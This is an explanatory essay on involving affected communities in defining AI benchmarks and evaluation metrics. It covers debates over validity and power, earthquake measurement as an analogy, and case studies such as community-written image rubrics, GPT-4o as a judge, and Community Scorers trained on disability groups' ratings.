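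This objection is serious because a public benchmark also affects people outside the group that helped write it. Suppose a patients' organization defines a good medical assistant as one that sends people to a doctor whenever it has any doubt. Developers tune their models to the benchmark, the models send more people to doctors, and everyone waits longer for an appointment. People outside the organization could fairly complain that nobody consulted them.

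Alexandrova and Fabian concede that their kind of close collaboration may be wrong for national statistics, which serve a large and varied population. A broad consultation may be better for these, such as the online poll "What matters to you?", which the UK's statistics office used when it chose measures of national wellbeing. But they doubt that public trust depends mainly on scientists staying neutral. Studies find that many things affect trust, and scientists could also lose it by avoiding concepts that matter to the public.

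Majorities can also overlook minorities. In *Envisioning Communities*, a paper on "AI for social good" projects, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue that adding up benefits across a whole population favors the majority, much as a model trained mostly on one class of examples neglects the others, and they would let the affected community judge whether a project does good. A national vote on what demeans disabled people could likewise overlook disabled people's views, since most voters would not be disabled.

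Schroeder could answer that an egalitarian public would want to protect disabled people. It probably would, but a benchmark maker couldn't learn from that general principle that the word "inspirational" can be demeaning. A sensible compromise is for the wider public to decide how to weigh groups' interests against each other, and for each group to have the main say about what harms its members.

### Whether harmful effects make a measure invalid

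Alexandrova and Fabian start from the power that a measure gives to its makers. Samuel Messick's account of validity, which is concerned with how people use scores, supports a different argument:

1. The effects of using a measure are evidence about its validity.
2. The people who experience those effects notice some of them before anyone else does.
3. Therefore, anyone who wants to validate the measure needs evidence from those people.

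Messick's critics reject the first premise. In 1997 the testing specialist James Popham argued that researchers should study the effects of tests, but that making those effects part of validity was confusing. He thought validity should concern only the accuracy of what people infer from scores. Borsboom and colleagues define validity by what causes the scores, which makes effects even less relevant. A bathroom scale that gives the right weight is accurate even if a coach uses it to bully a teenage wrestler. If bad effects could make a test invalid, anyone who disliked a result could dismiss the test. For example, a developer might call a chemistry-risk benchmark invalid because a poor result had lost the company a contract.

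Messick's position was narrower than this suggests. He held that a harmful effect counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the test, which either leaves out part of the concept or picks up something irrelevant. The developer's lost contract isn't evidence of either fault if the model really is dangerous. The health-cost algorithm's unfair effect did come from such a fault, because its cost measure left out part of patients' needs.

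The critics could reply that the omission made the measure invalid, and the unfair effect only helped researchers find the omission. That is probably the clearer description. But there is still reason to listen to affected people, because anyone checking a measure needs whatever helps them find its faults. Whoever decides to use the measure also has to consider its effects, whether or not they are part of "validity".

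Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that if most questions in a benchmark of factual knowledge are about Western countries, developers have little reason to pay for data about other regions, since it wouldn't raise their scores. Their models then remain worse on those regions, and the benchmark doesn't detect the problem. The people most likely to notice are those who ask about their own region and get wrong answers. Branford and Kraft don't estimate how large this effect is, but an evaluator could test for it by collecting these people's questions and comparing the models' accuracy by region.

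The argument from consequences gives affected people a fairly limited role as witnesses, who can report an effect only after someone has started using the measure. A team that wants to prevent harm would have to ask them beforehand what they expect to happen, and their predictions may be less reliable than their reports.

### Who gets to set the standard

Branford and Kraft want affected people to have more authority than a witness has. Their argument is about justice and power, and in outline it runs:

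1. People who set influential benchmarks help determine which research gets attention and money, and which systems the public trusts.
2. A few well-funded institutions set most of the influential benchmarks, while many people who live with the results have no real say.
3. This is unjust if the institutions could change it and don't.
4. Therefore, they should share their authority over benchmarks.

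To support the second premise, Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks by Kraft and two colleagues. Elite Western institutions had created most of them, and several had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Branford and Kraft also describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a very difficult math benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until then, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems.

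Branford and Kraft find in benchmarking four of the five "faces of oppression" that the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished. Exploitation occurs when many researchers work to improve scores on public benchmarks and large companies collect most of the benefit. Marginalization affects researchers who can't afford the computing power to compete, or who work on languages that the main benchmarks ignore. Cultural imperialism occurs when one group's standards pass for neutral ones. They use "powerlessness" to mean taking part without authority over the terms.

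Powerlessness matters most for anyone who plans to involve a community. A paid annotator may label thousands of comments as toxic or harmless but has to follow the client's guidelines. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote, but they didn't decide that votes should determine the ranking. Branford and Kraft cite critics who say that companies wrongly market such voting as democratic while collecting free labor from voters. They prefer evaluations that communities lead, so that the people who do the work also benefit from it and can change how it is done.

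They call the injustice "avoidable", a term for harms that nobody set out to cause but powerful people could end, such as homelessness in a rich country. They don't accuse most researchers of doing anything wrong.

Branford and Kraft argue that publishing a benchmark gives its makers very little power unless the field treats it as a standard, and that researchers who ignore the existing standards may damage their careers. This is their reply to the objection that benchmarking is already open to everyone, since any group can publish a benchmark and others can adopt it if it is good. The reply is a good one, because few people would read a model's score on a benchmark they had never heard of.

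Their argument is weaker in two other places. Companies may neglect a language because few of its speakers would pay for the product, in which case a better benchmark wouldn't help much. Branford and Kraft also make a single case for small laboratories and marginalized users, though the two groups may want different things. If a large company gave a small laboratory a say in its benchmarks, patients would be no better off.

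Thomas and Uminsky make a more modest recommendation. They note that other researchers have proposed publishing detailed documentation so that affected people can understand a finished model, and they would also include those people when a team first develops its metrics. They borrow questions from an ethics toolkit for engineers, such as whose interests the team has assumed rather than asked about. The hospital's team could go through these at its first meeting. By Branford and Kraft's standard, though, a team that asked patients for their views and then made every decision itself would still leave the patients powerless.

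### The earthquake objection

Involving people without technical training in measurement might produce worse measures. Alexandrova and Fabian admit this, but think some compromise is worthwhile if the alternative is to give specialists too much authority. Ohnesorge has a more fundamental worry that a measure may be unable to both respect people's values and be truly quantitative.

Ohnesorge calls a measure "quantitative" when scientists can justify adding and subtracting its results. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 15 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 25. Showing this for temperature took a great deal of work, and readings had to stay stable under controlled conditions and agree across instruments. Ohnesorge argues that everyone who wants to match measures to people's values, including Schroeder, relies on the undefended assumption that there are many routes to a successful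 quantity. Values differ between groups, countries and periods, and each set of values would need its own route.

His counterexample is earthquake size. Early seismologists used *intensity* scales, which rated the shaking and its effects at a particular place. The Rossi–Forel scale had ten levels, and its criteria included seismograph readings, "general panic" and "great disaster". Scientists often designed these scales with people in earthquake-prone regions, who also sent in reports. The resulting maps showed where the ground had shaken most and could help people decide where to build and what building laws should require.

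Earthquake intensity was not a true quantity. There was no reason to think the step from level III to level V was the same size as the step from VI to VIII. The different signs of intensity also didn't rise together, so one town could get a higher level for its damage than for its seismograph readings.

In 1935 Charles Richter introduced *magnitude*, which gives each earthquake a single number. In simplified form it is

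M = log₁₀(A / A₀),

where A is the largest wave on a seismograph at a known distance from the earthquake, and A₀ is the wave that a standard small earthquake would produce at that distance. A wave ten times as large adds 1 to the magnitude. Keiiti Aki's later measure, the *seismic moment*, describes what happens at the source:

moment = rigidity of the rock × area of the fault that slipped × distance it slipped.

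If the same area of the same rock slips twice as far, the moment doubles. Different instruments in different regions give consistent values, and scientists have used them to make discoveries about the Earth's interior. But the number no longer describes what residents had cared about, such as whether their street shook harder than the next one. Ohnesorge concludes that seismologists succeeded because they left residents' values out and changed what "earthquake size" meant.

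He turns this into a dilemma:

1. Scientists should match the value-laden choices in a quantitative measure to the values of the people affected.
2. To turn something into a quantity, scientists have to change its definition.
3. Frequently, the new definition can't serve the values that the old one served.
4. Therefore, scientists frequently should not quantify.

Ohnesorge argues that anyone who wants to quantify and accepts the second and third premises should give up the first rather than accept the conclusion. He still thinks measures need to be legitimate, but he would look for a standard that leaves scientists free to make unpopular choices as long as the result serves people's interests in the medium or long term. He leaves its details for later work.

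Ohnesorge supports the word "frequently" in the third premise with only one detailed case. Because about a century of work on intensity had produced no clear progress toward a quantity, he infers that the change of meaning was necessary. That is suggestive, but seismologists can also measure the ground's acceleration at a particular site. Acceleration is a true quantity, and it is much closer to what residents care about than the seismic moment is. So seismology may have needed several measures for different purposes, without having to choose between a quantity and residents' interests.

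Ohnesorge's paper appeared in August 2025 and doesn't seem to have received a published reply yet, but Alexandrova and Fabian had already answered part of it in an earlier paper. They say that true wellbeing may not be quantifiable, and that a collaboration may end with a compromised measure or none. They also note that most wellbeing scales only rank people. They therefore don't promise the kind of quantity that Ohnesorge says their approach can't deliver.

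Most benchmarks don't need quantification. Mari (2017) argues that quantification is neither necessary nor sufficient for measurement. A hospital choosing one of four models needs to know which is best, and it can find that out without knowing whether the gap between first and second equals the gap between second and third. For this purpose, the hospital could accept Ohnesorge's conclusion and not quantify.

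But even a ranking has to meet some of his requirements. The signs on the Rossi–Forel scale sometimes disagreed about which place had the stronger shaking, and the criteria in a community's definition can disagree too. Suppose disabled people say that a model demeans them if it uses slurs, repeats stereotypes or praises them for ordinary activities. If model A does better on slurs and stereotypes and model B does better on praise, there is no overall ranking until someone decides how much each fault matters. The benchmark maker could ask the group for weights, or publish three scores and let readers choose.

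The objection is strongest when people want to say how much better one model is, or how quickly models are improving. Equal gains in a score may represent unequal amounts of progress, as they did on Kearns's transformed scale. Comparisons over time also require a fixed definition. If a community revises its definition of demeaning text every year, this year's scores may be fairer than last year's but won't be comparable with them. A regulator who wants a single scale for every model and country may not be able to satisfy everyone the scale affects.

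Seismologists eventually found they needed the residents' reports as well. In this century they revived intensity scales because a single number for each earthquake was of little use for mapping risk, and because they wanted to understand how events at the source produce shaking at the surface. A hospital could similarly keep one fixed memory test for comparing new models with old ones, and also use a rating of lapses that patients define and can revise.

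## Working with a community to define a measure

Before patients can define a rating of the model's lapses, the hospital's team has to decide how to work with them. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, found no agreed minimum standards for participation in AI, but earlier projects suggest a sensible order of work:

1. *Decide who is affected*, and whether to ask many people briefly or a few in depth.
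2. *Decide what they may change*, which could be the wording, the definition, or whether to run the test at all.
3. *Agree on terms and pay*, including who owns the result.
4. *Draw out the definition* through interviews, discussion or reactions to examples.
5. *Turn it into a rubric*, a list of criteria for marking each output.
6. *Check the rubric with them*, preferably on new examples.
7. *Report what the team did not adopt*, and why.

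### Who takes part and what they may change

The model's lapses affect patients, relatives who speak for them, and clinicians who rely on its memory. The team can't hold long discussions with all of them. Tennison's *The thick and thin of public involvement* distinguishes "thin" methods such as polls, which collect quick reactions from many people, from "thick" ones, in which members of a small group get to know one another and argue things through. Polls show what people think now, though opinions that nobody has challenged can change quickly. Small groups produce more considered views, but outsiders may ask why those few people should decide.

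A team can combine the two. In an example Tennison quotes, organizers in Taiwan sent 200,000 text messages about fake investment advertisements, and anyone could help set the agenda online. A demographically representative group of 450 citizens then discussed proposals at tables of ten, and the final package won more than 85% support across parties. The hospital could similarly survey all its patients about lapses and then ask a dozen of them to work on the definition.

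Birhane and colleagues note that an open invitation usually leaves out the worst-off, people who read poorly, and people with no time to spare. The team already suspects that the memory test may be wrong for patients who describe their symptoms in a second language, so it should deliberately recruit some of these patients and provide interpreters.

The team also has to decide how much of the project these people may change. Birhane and colleagues describe three kinds of participation, which overlap in practice. When the aim is to improve a system's performance, participants usually get small fixed tasks such as labeling data. When the aim is to improve the design process, they may join focus groups and influence the product, but they can't question whether it should exist. In "collective exploration", the community sets the agenda and can abandon the project.

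Masakhane, a community of more than 400 people working on African languages, is close to the last kind. Its members voted on meeting agendas, moved freely between roles, and produced 46 machine translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that companies could still use this work to improve their own products and give nothing back. Māori speakers in New Zealand guarded against that. They recorded and labeled 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, which was enough to build speech recognition tools, and then refused to share the recordings with companies. A community that wants others to use its benchmark can't keep this much control, because developers have to be able to run it.

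Few hospitals would give patients full control of a test. Birhane and colleagues list 17 questions for anyone planning a participatory project, and several would help here. Can participants question whether the tool should exist? Can their comments reopen earlier decisions, such as where the data came from or how the team will evaluate harm? If not, the team should tell patients before they agree to take part.

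### When annotation counts as participation

Many people who help make benchmarks have no say in what the benchmarks measure. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the images in ImageNet. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) explains that annotators typically receive categories, data and instructions, and can only assign labels.

People disagree over what counts as participation. Practitioners interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) included contributing data, which could make almost everyone who uses the internet a participant. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) maps participatory AI projects, and includes only those for which public documents show that affected people could influence decisions about the system. The stricter test is more useful, since under the looser one any company that scraped a patients' forum could say that patients had taken part. *Reimagining Data Work*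 lists decisions that annotators could help make, including how to define the labels, which data to use, how to settle disagreements, and what others may later do with the results.

Even when annotators only give labels, a team has to know what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles. The paper is about training language models on human judgments, but the same roles exist in evaluation.

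| | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What annotators do | Apply the designers' views to new cases | Tell the designers about facts, or about what a community thinks | Decide on behalf of a wider population |
| Whom to choose | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge or, for a community's views, a representative sample | A random or representative sample |
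| A suitable question | Which answer best fits our policy? | Is this answer true? Would most people find it offensive? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
| How to check the labels | Compare them with the designers' own | For facts, see whether annotators agree; for a community's views, expect differences | Expect differences, and use a fair rule to settle them |
| If the designers disagree | They can overrule the annotators | They should take the labels into account | They should normally accept the decision |

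Coyne recommends splitting a task into parts and choosing the community's role in each. In the hospital, clerks could extend the team's rules for formatting a record. Pharmacists could give evidence about whether it is dangerous for the model to forget a particular drug. A representative group of patients could have authority over how much it matters when the model forgets someone's preferred name.

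Mixing up the roles causes problems. For example, a team might tell patients that they will decide which lapses are serious, then drop any patient whose answers differ too much from the staff's. The team would be promising patients authority but using them only to repeat the staff's judgments.

Coyne argues that annotators can have authority over designers who hire them and write their instructions. Governments create independent agencies that can overrule or supervise them, and Coyne says designers could likewise set up a process and then stay out of it. This is possible, but a government usually binds itself by law, so the hospital would need at least a written promise to accept the patients' decision within stated limits.

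The same document should cover pay, credit, ownership and the right to withdraw. It should also say what happens if a criterion that patients consider essential fails a statistical check. Alexandrova and Fabian point out that in health research these checks usually come last, so their results often override what patients said at the start.

### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Alexandrova and Fabian tried their own approach with Turn2us, a national charity that gives emergency grants to people in financial trouble, helps them apply for welfare benefits, and campaigns for policies to reduce poverty. Turn2us wanted to know whether its work helped its clients thrive. Thriving is a thick concept close to wellbeing, but it also involves time, because it means learning to live well.

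The project began with a survey in the charity's newsletter, which drew 1,550 responses from people who used its services. The questions covered what thriving meant to them, what they thought of the classic theories of wellbeing, and what others misunderstood about thriving for people in their circumstances. The last question is a good one because it invites people to correct the researchers.

The answers went to a working group with equal numbers of people who had experienced sudden financial insecurity, Turn2us employees, and researchers who study thriving and poverty. A Turn2us employee chaired the meetings and drew up a "social contract" to stop anyone from dominating them. The project paid its partners the London living wage and planned to credit them as co-authors.

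Each client, academic and charity staff member in the working group interviewed at least one person from each of the other two groups, whereas in most research of this kind academics interview clients. After 23 interviews, the researchers sorted the answers into themes and proposed ways to organize them. The rest of the group debated these proposals and checked them against clients' experience and the charity's practical needs.

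Once the group agreed on a theory of thriving, it consulted the charity's board and held a workshop with 12 more people who had lived expertise. Most of their suggestions changed the wording and presentation rather than the theory. The group then asked newsletter readers about its report in a second survey.

The plan for the instrument changed most. Turn2us had wanted a measure to track its effectiveness, but the group soon realized that a single measure wouldn't suit everything the charity did. Some existing questionnaires were too long for a person who desperately needed money, and standard wellbeing questions barely registered the difference the charity's help made. When Alexandrova and Fabian wrote their paper, the group had an agreed definition, some draft questions, and ideas for fitting them into the charity's work, but no validated scale.

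In Wallach and colleagues' terms, this is a systematized concept and the start of a measurement instrument. The case is good evidence that people with very different expertise can agree on a detailed definition, but weak evidence that the definition is better than one the researchers would have written alone, because there was no such version to compare it with. Newsletter readers may also be more confident or more settled than the charity's other clients, and Alexandrova and Fabian don't report how many of them endorsed the final theory.

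### Judging pictures of six objects

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) went as far as producing scores for a narrower concept, whether AI-generated pictures of culturally important objects were "culturally appropriate". The communities defined what that meant.

They worked with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 8 people from the Indian state of Kerala, and 9 from neighboring Tamil Nadu. Members of the research team belonged to each community and chose two objects for each:

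- for blind and low-vision people, a guide cane and a braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille);
- for Kerala, the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat;
- for Tamil Nadu, the Mridangam, a two-headed drum, and Pallanguzhi, a board game.

The online workshops were nominally an hour long, but the British ones took 45 to 90 minutes and the Indian ones took two hours. Participants in India met in groups of four or five. In the UK, each blind participant brought a partner they knew well, who was usually sighted, and the facilitator read out a description of every picture. A blind member of the research team had written a template for these descriptions so that they all covered the same features.

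The facilitator showed up to 10 pictures of each British object and 16 of each Indian one, and asked whether each picture could represent the object to the public. Some were real photographs, but many were AI-generated and had mistakes. Participants then listed the features that mattered most. Starting with flawed pictures probably helped, because people may not think to mention that a cane has a straight handle until they come across one that doesn't. Blind participants imagined holding the canes and considered whether they could read the braille by touch.

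British participants received £75 and Indian participants a voucher for 500 rupees, worth about £5. Prices are lower in India, but not 15 times lower, and the Indian workshops were longer. A team that works in several countries should set pay by a common standard, such as the local living wage, and publish that standard.

### From comments to a rubric

After the workshops, the researchers separated the features that participants had mentioned from their reasons for mentioning them. They left out features that participants disagreed about or considered minor, and turned the rest into yes-or-no criteria. If cᵢ is 1 when a picture meets criterion i and 0 when it doesn't, the score for K criteria is

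S = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_K,

so a picture gets 1 only if it meets every criterion. This is simple, but it treats a candy-cane stripe as just as bad as a cane that nobody could use.

For comparison, Johnson and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4o to write a rubric for each object. These are the two rubrics for a guide cane:

| Feature | Rubric from the workshops | Rubric from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
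| Shape | A long stick (5 feet), not deformed | A long, slender stick |
| Color | Has white sections | Mostly white, with a red band near the bottom |
| Handle | Not curved | Comfortable to grip, often with a looped strap |
| Tip | Has a tip at the bottom | Has a tip made for contact with the ground |
| Other objects | Not a wooden walking stick; no candy-cane stripes | No decoration unrelated to its function |

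The workshop criteria are meant to ensure that a blind person could use the cane and that nobody would mistake it for an object that mainly sighted people use. Participants said that walking sticks are mainly used by sighted people, and they were disappointed when a picture confused the two. GPT-4o's rubric doesn't rule out a curved handle, so a white walking stick might pass.

GPT-4o's rubric also required a red band on the cane. The researchers had learned in the workshops that red tape often signals that the person is deafblind, and participants disagreed about whether a picture of a cane with red tape was suitable. The workshop rubric therefore doesn't mention red tape, while a picture of a plain white cane would fail under GPT-4o's rubric.

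GPT-4o's rubric for the braille notetaker was worse, because it required a screen, which a blind person can't read. Its rubric for the Mridangam left out the black circle on each drumhead that gives the drum its tone. But its rubric for the Kasavu saree was close to the community's, except that it allowed silk, while participants insisted on cotton. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might describe these objects more accurately. Johnson and colleagues suggest having community members review a model's draft first, and holding full workshops if they find serious mistakes.

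Even a complete set of facts about an object doesn't determine how a community wants others to see it. Many notetaking devices for blind people have a QWERTY keyboard, but blind participants consistently preferred pictures of devices with a braille keyboard, because these emphasize touch and fit their campaigns for more public investment in accessible technology. A language model could report this preference if someone had written about it, but the preference would still have to come from blind people.

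### Whether a model judge could apply the rubrics

Johnson and colleagues then generated 50 new pictures of each object with five image models. The lead researcher for each rubric marked the pictures by hand, and GPT-4o, acting as a model judge, also marked them. The last column below, calculated from the first, shows the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

| Object | Researcher accepted | GPT-4o accepted | Agreement | Agreement if the judge rejected everything |
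|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o agreed with the researcher on 78% to 88% of the pictures, but for five of the six objects a judge that rejected everything would have done at least as well. Overall agreement is therefore a poor test of a judge when nearly all the pictures are bad. Of the roughly ten notetaker pictures that GPT-4o accepted, the researcher had accepted only two or three. GPT-4o was much more useful for guide canes, where the researcher agreed with about three-quarters of its acceptances.

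Results for individual criteria partly explain this. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections. But the researcher found nine deformed canes among the 50, and GPT-4o typically noticed only one of them. GPT-4o judged the braille valid in 66% of the notetaker pictures, while the researcher judged it valid in 10%. Agreement was above 80% for 44% of the 48 criteria and below 50% for 10% of them. GPT-4o did worst on shapes, arrangements and materials, which include many of the features that participants cared about most.

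The scoring rule also compounds small errors. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time on each of seven criteria, and its errors are independent. A picture that meets all seven would then pass only 0.95⁷, or about 70%, of the time. A team that plans to use a model judge should therefore test it on each criterion and have people judge the ones it can't judge reliably.

But people also had trouble with the rubrics. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, marked the same pictures. For five objects, the two researchers' final verdicts agreed on at least 88% of the pictures, but high agreement was easy to reach because so few pictures were acceptable. For guide canes they agreed on only 64%, a lower rate than GPT-4o's.

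Some of the wording was unclear. The second researcher took "sections that are a white color" to mean at least two white sections, when one was enough. The saree rubric ruled out "heavy embellishments", and its author remembered that participants had accepted a patterned gold border but disliked decoration on the rest of the cloth. The second researcher didn't know this and rejected any decoration. Because the rubric left out this distinction, neither a colleague nor a model could apply it. Clearer wording and a few example pictures of borderline cases would help both.

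### Checking the rubric and reporting what it leaves out

To check the rubrics against the communities' views, the researchers applied them to the pictures from the workshops. The results matched the majority view of participants on about 71 of 84 pictures, or 85%. Rejecting every picture would have matched the majority view on 60. The Mridangam rubric rejected all 16 pictures of the instrument and still matched the majority view on 14.

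The test is also weak because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, the participants' comments on these same pictures had shaped the rubrics. A better check would use new pictures and new judgments. The hospital's team could write its rubric, apply it to conversations that patients haven't seen, and ask the patients which verdicts are wrong. It should also give the rubric to a nurse who missed the meetings, since a second reader quickly finds unclear wording.

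The final step is to report what the team left out, as Johnson and colleagues do for the red tape. Their paper also discusses participants' preference for braille keyboards, but the finished rubric accepts a QWERTY keyboard as well, so someone who had only the rubric wouldn't know about that preference. A table listing each request, the decision and the reason would fix this.

Such a record also helps outsiders judge how much influence participants had. *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) notes that organizers have traditionally counted how many people attended and how diverse they were. Some now document how plans changed in response to participants' input, as Boston did with its *Smart City Playbook*. Counting changes can also mislead, since a team could accept twenty corrections to the wording and refuse the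 most important request. The 12 extra participants at the Turn2us workshop changed little beyond the wording, perhaps because the working group had done its job well or because the theory was nearly finished when they arrived.

### How participation goes wrong

Birhane and colleagues quote a 1968 French poster that conjugates the verb "participate", beginning with "I participate, you participate" and ending with "they profit". In a worse case they describe, British colonial administrators in the 1920s governed through local chiefs, which made colonial rule look participatory while obliging local people to follow its rules.

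The most common failure today is probably mistaking consultation for power. Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in the 1960s, argued that participation without a transfer of power lets the powerful claim that they considered every side. Johnson and colleagues openly describe their workshops as consultation, in which participants gave their views but did not control the research. Consultation is fine if everyone understands these limits, and a one-off workshop takes less of people's time than a year of meetings. But a company misleads people if it holds such a workshop and then advertises its benchmark as "community-led".

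Teams can also fail by treating participants as cheap labor. Paying annotators solves only part of this, because they may still not know what the finished system will do. Johnson and colleagues warn that even a well-run evaluation may bring participants no direct benefit, such as better pictures of their culture, and urge teams to tell them so in advance.

Teams can also mistake one person's view for a whole group's. The four people who discussed Pallanguzhi disagreed about 63% of the pictures, so a researcher who had asked only one of them might have written quite a different rubric. Johnson and colleagues treat participants as experts on their own experience, not as representatives of their communities. By Coyne's standard, people recruited through mailing lists and personal networks can supply evidence but don't have authority over everyone who shares their identity. The hospital should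 likewise not assume that a patient who chairs a support group speaks for other patients, even if that patient is well informed.

Birhane and colleagues caution that participation organized by a private company can't replace democratic decisions. Patients can help a hospital decide which lapses to count, but legislators and regulators should decide whether hospitals may use such models at all.

### What NIST asks for

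Official guidance in the United States recommends less than any of this. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has a "Measure" function, which covers how organizations assess AI risks. It recommends consulting affected communities, users and outside experts to support these assessments, as necessary given how much risk the organization will tolerate. It also recommends that organizations give affected communities ways to report problems and appeal a system's results, and build this feedback into their evaluation metrics. An organization could follow these recommendations without letting anyone outside it help define what it measures.

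The framework is voluntary, as OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The provisions on consulting affected communities aren't on that list, but the revision could still remove them.

A buyer can require more through a contract. Saxena and colleagues describe a procurement strategy in Amsterdam under which companies selling AI to the city must show how they will involve citizens throughout a project, though the city was still working out how to evaluate this. The hospital could likewise make its supplier test each new version of the model against the patients' rubric and give patients the results.

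## Turning a community's judgement into an automatic score

A dozen patients could mark a few hundred conversations against their rubric, but the hospital's model may hold thousands a week, and every new version needs another test. The team therefore needs a way to apply the patients' standard without them. It could give the written rubric to a model judge, although the one Johnson and colleagues tried often missed the features people cared about most. It could also train a model to predict how patients would rate each conversation.

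In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and three other institutions tried the second approach on AI-generated pictures of disabled people. They trained models, which they call Community Scorers, to measure "preferred representation", the way a community wishes to appear in pictures.

### From photographs to ratings

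The researchers worked with three nonprofits: one in Kenya for people who are blind or have low vision, one in Kenya for people of short stature, and one in the US for people with dwarfism. Each received money for three or four months of work, and someone at each volunteered to lead the project.

Each organization first assembled a library of 400 real photographs of its community, grouped by themes such as education and employment, with a description of what mattered in each. The Kenyan blindness organization, which represents more than 3,000 learners, held a workshop with 16 people and then consulted more than 50 during school visits. It wanted pictures to show learners with their hands correctly placed on a device, studying alongside sighted classmates. Such a picture could earn a high rating even if the braille machine looked slightly wrong, whereas it might have scored zero under Johnson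 and colleagues' rubrics, which fail a picture for one missed criterion.

The researchers then picked 100 descriptions at random from each library and gave them to three image generators, which made 300 pictures per community. Each community's lead rated its pictures from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). In early trials, leads had compared pictures two at a time, but they couldn't consistently say whether a picture that made a disabled adult look childish was worse than one that left out the disability. They also had trouble judging representation separately from image quality, so each picture got a single overall rating.

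Finally, the researchers fine-tuned Phi-4-Multimodal, a fairly small model that reads text and images. They trained one copy per community on 70% of the lead's ratings and used the rest to choose the best version. Training took two to three hours on one chip, while the human work took months. One organization didn't supply all 300 ratings, and its scorer was unreliable.

For the final test, the researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, such as "A blind person cooking", and used the same three generators. The same leads rated 90 to 120 of the new pictures.

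### Two measures of agreement

The researchers used two statistics to compare automatic scores with the leads' ratings. *Kendall's τ* looks only at order. It takes every possible pair of pictures and checks whether the metric and the lead prefer the same one:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five pictures make ten pairs. If the metric orders seven pairs as the lead does and three the other way, τ is 0.4. A random order gives about 0 on average. Two pictures often get the same rating, and versions of the formula differ in how they treat these ties.

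*Quadratic weighted kappa* also considers how far apart two ratings are:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between ratings of the same picture) / (average squared difference if ratings are paired at random).

Suppose the lead rates four pictures 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the scorer gives them 2, 2, 4 and 4. The squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. If every rating from the lead is paired with every rating from the scorer, the squared differences average 3.5, so κ = 1 − 0.5/3.5, or about 0.86. Squaring makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa works only when both sets of ratings use the same scale. Most image metrics don't use the lead's scale, so the main comparison uses τ.

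### Whether the scorers beat ordinary metrics

These are the values of τ on the new pictures:

| Metric | What it measures | Kenya, blindness | Kenya, short stature | US, dwarfism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | Match between picture and prompt | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | Appeal to people in general | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| VQ² | Match with the prompt, checked by questions | 0.00 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
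| CAIRE | Cultural relevance | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | Match with the prompt, rated by a model | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without the training | Preferred representation | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | Preferred representation | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The Community Scorer came first in every column. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means that it put 75% of pairs in the same order as the lead, while 0.22 means 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Kappa was 0.24 for the blindness organization, 0.46 for Kenyans of short stature and 0.44 for the American group. The last two rank in the opposite order on τ, so the data don't show which of those two scorers is better.

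Most of the other metrics are easy to beat. CLIPScore, for example, can detect whether a picture contains a blind person cooking, but it wasn't designed to judge whether blind people would like the picture. The untrained Phi-4 is a more informative comparison, because it received a description of the community and instructions to rate how well each picture represented that community. It did no better than chance, and all three trained scorers beat it by a statistically significant margin.

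The gains over LLaVAScore, the best ready-made metric overall, were 0.07, 0.15 and 0.16, with p-values of 0.19, 0.08 and 0.03. Because the researchers made three comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and none of the gains met that threshold. But all three gains are positive, and combining their p-values by Fisher's method gives about 0.02 if the tests are independent, so the scorers probably have some real advantage over LLaVAScore. That advantage is smaller and less certain than their advantage over CLIPScore.

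### Using the scorers as a filter

The researchers also tested the scorers as filters that would show users only pictures scoring 4 or 5. They counted a picture as good if the lead had rated it 4 or 5 and bad if 1 or 2.

The untrained model let through 95% to 100% of both good and bad pictures, so comparing a scorer with it is much like comparing the scorer with no filter. The Community Scorers let through 20% to 50% of the bad pictures, depending on the community, and 69% to 90% of the good ones. Users would notice the improvement, but if half the pictures were bad to begin with, between 18% and 42% of those let through would still be bad.

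The reduction in bad pictures was significant for all three communities, but the numbers are small. For Kenyans of short stature, the p-value of 0.008 corresponds to eight bad pictures that the trained scorer rejected and the untrained one accepted. With seven such pictures, the result would not have been significant after correction. The researchers didn't report a filter based on LLaVAScore, which would have been a harder test.

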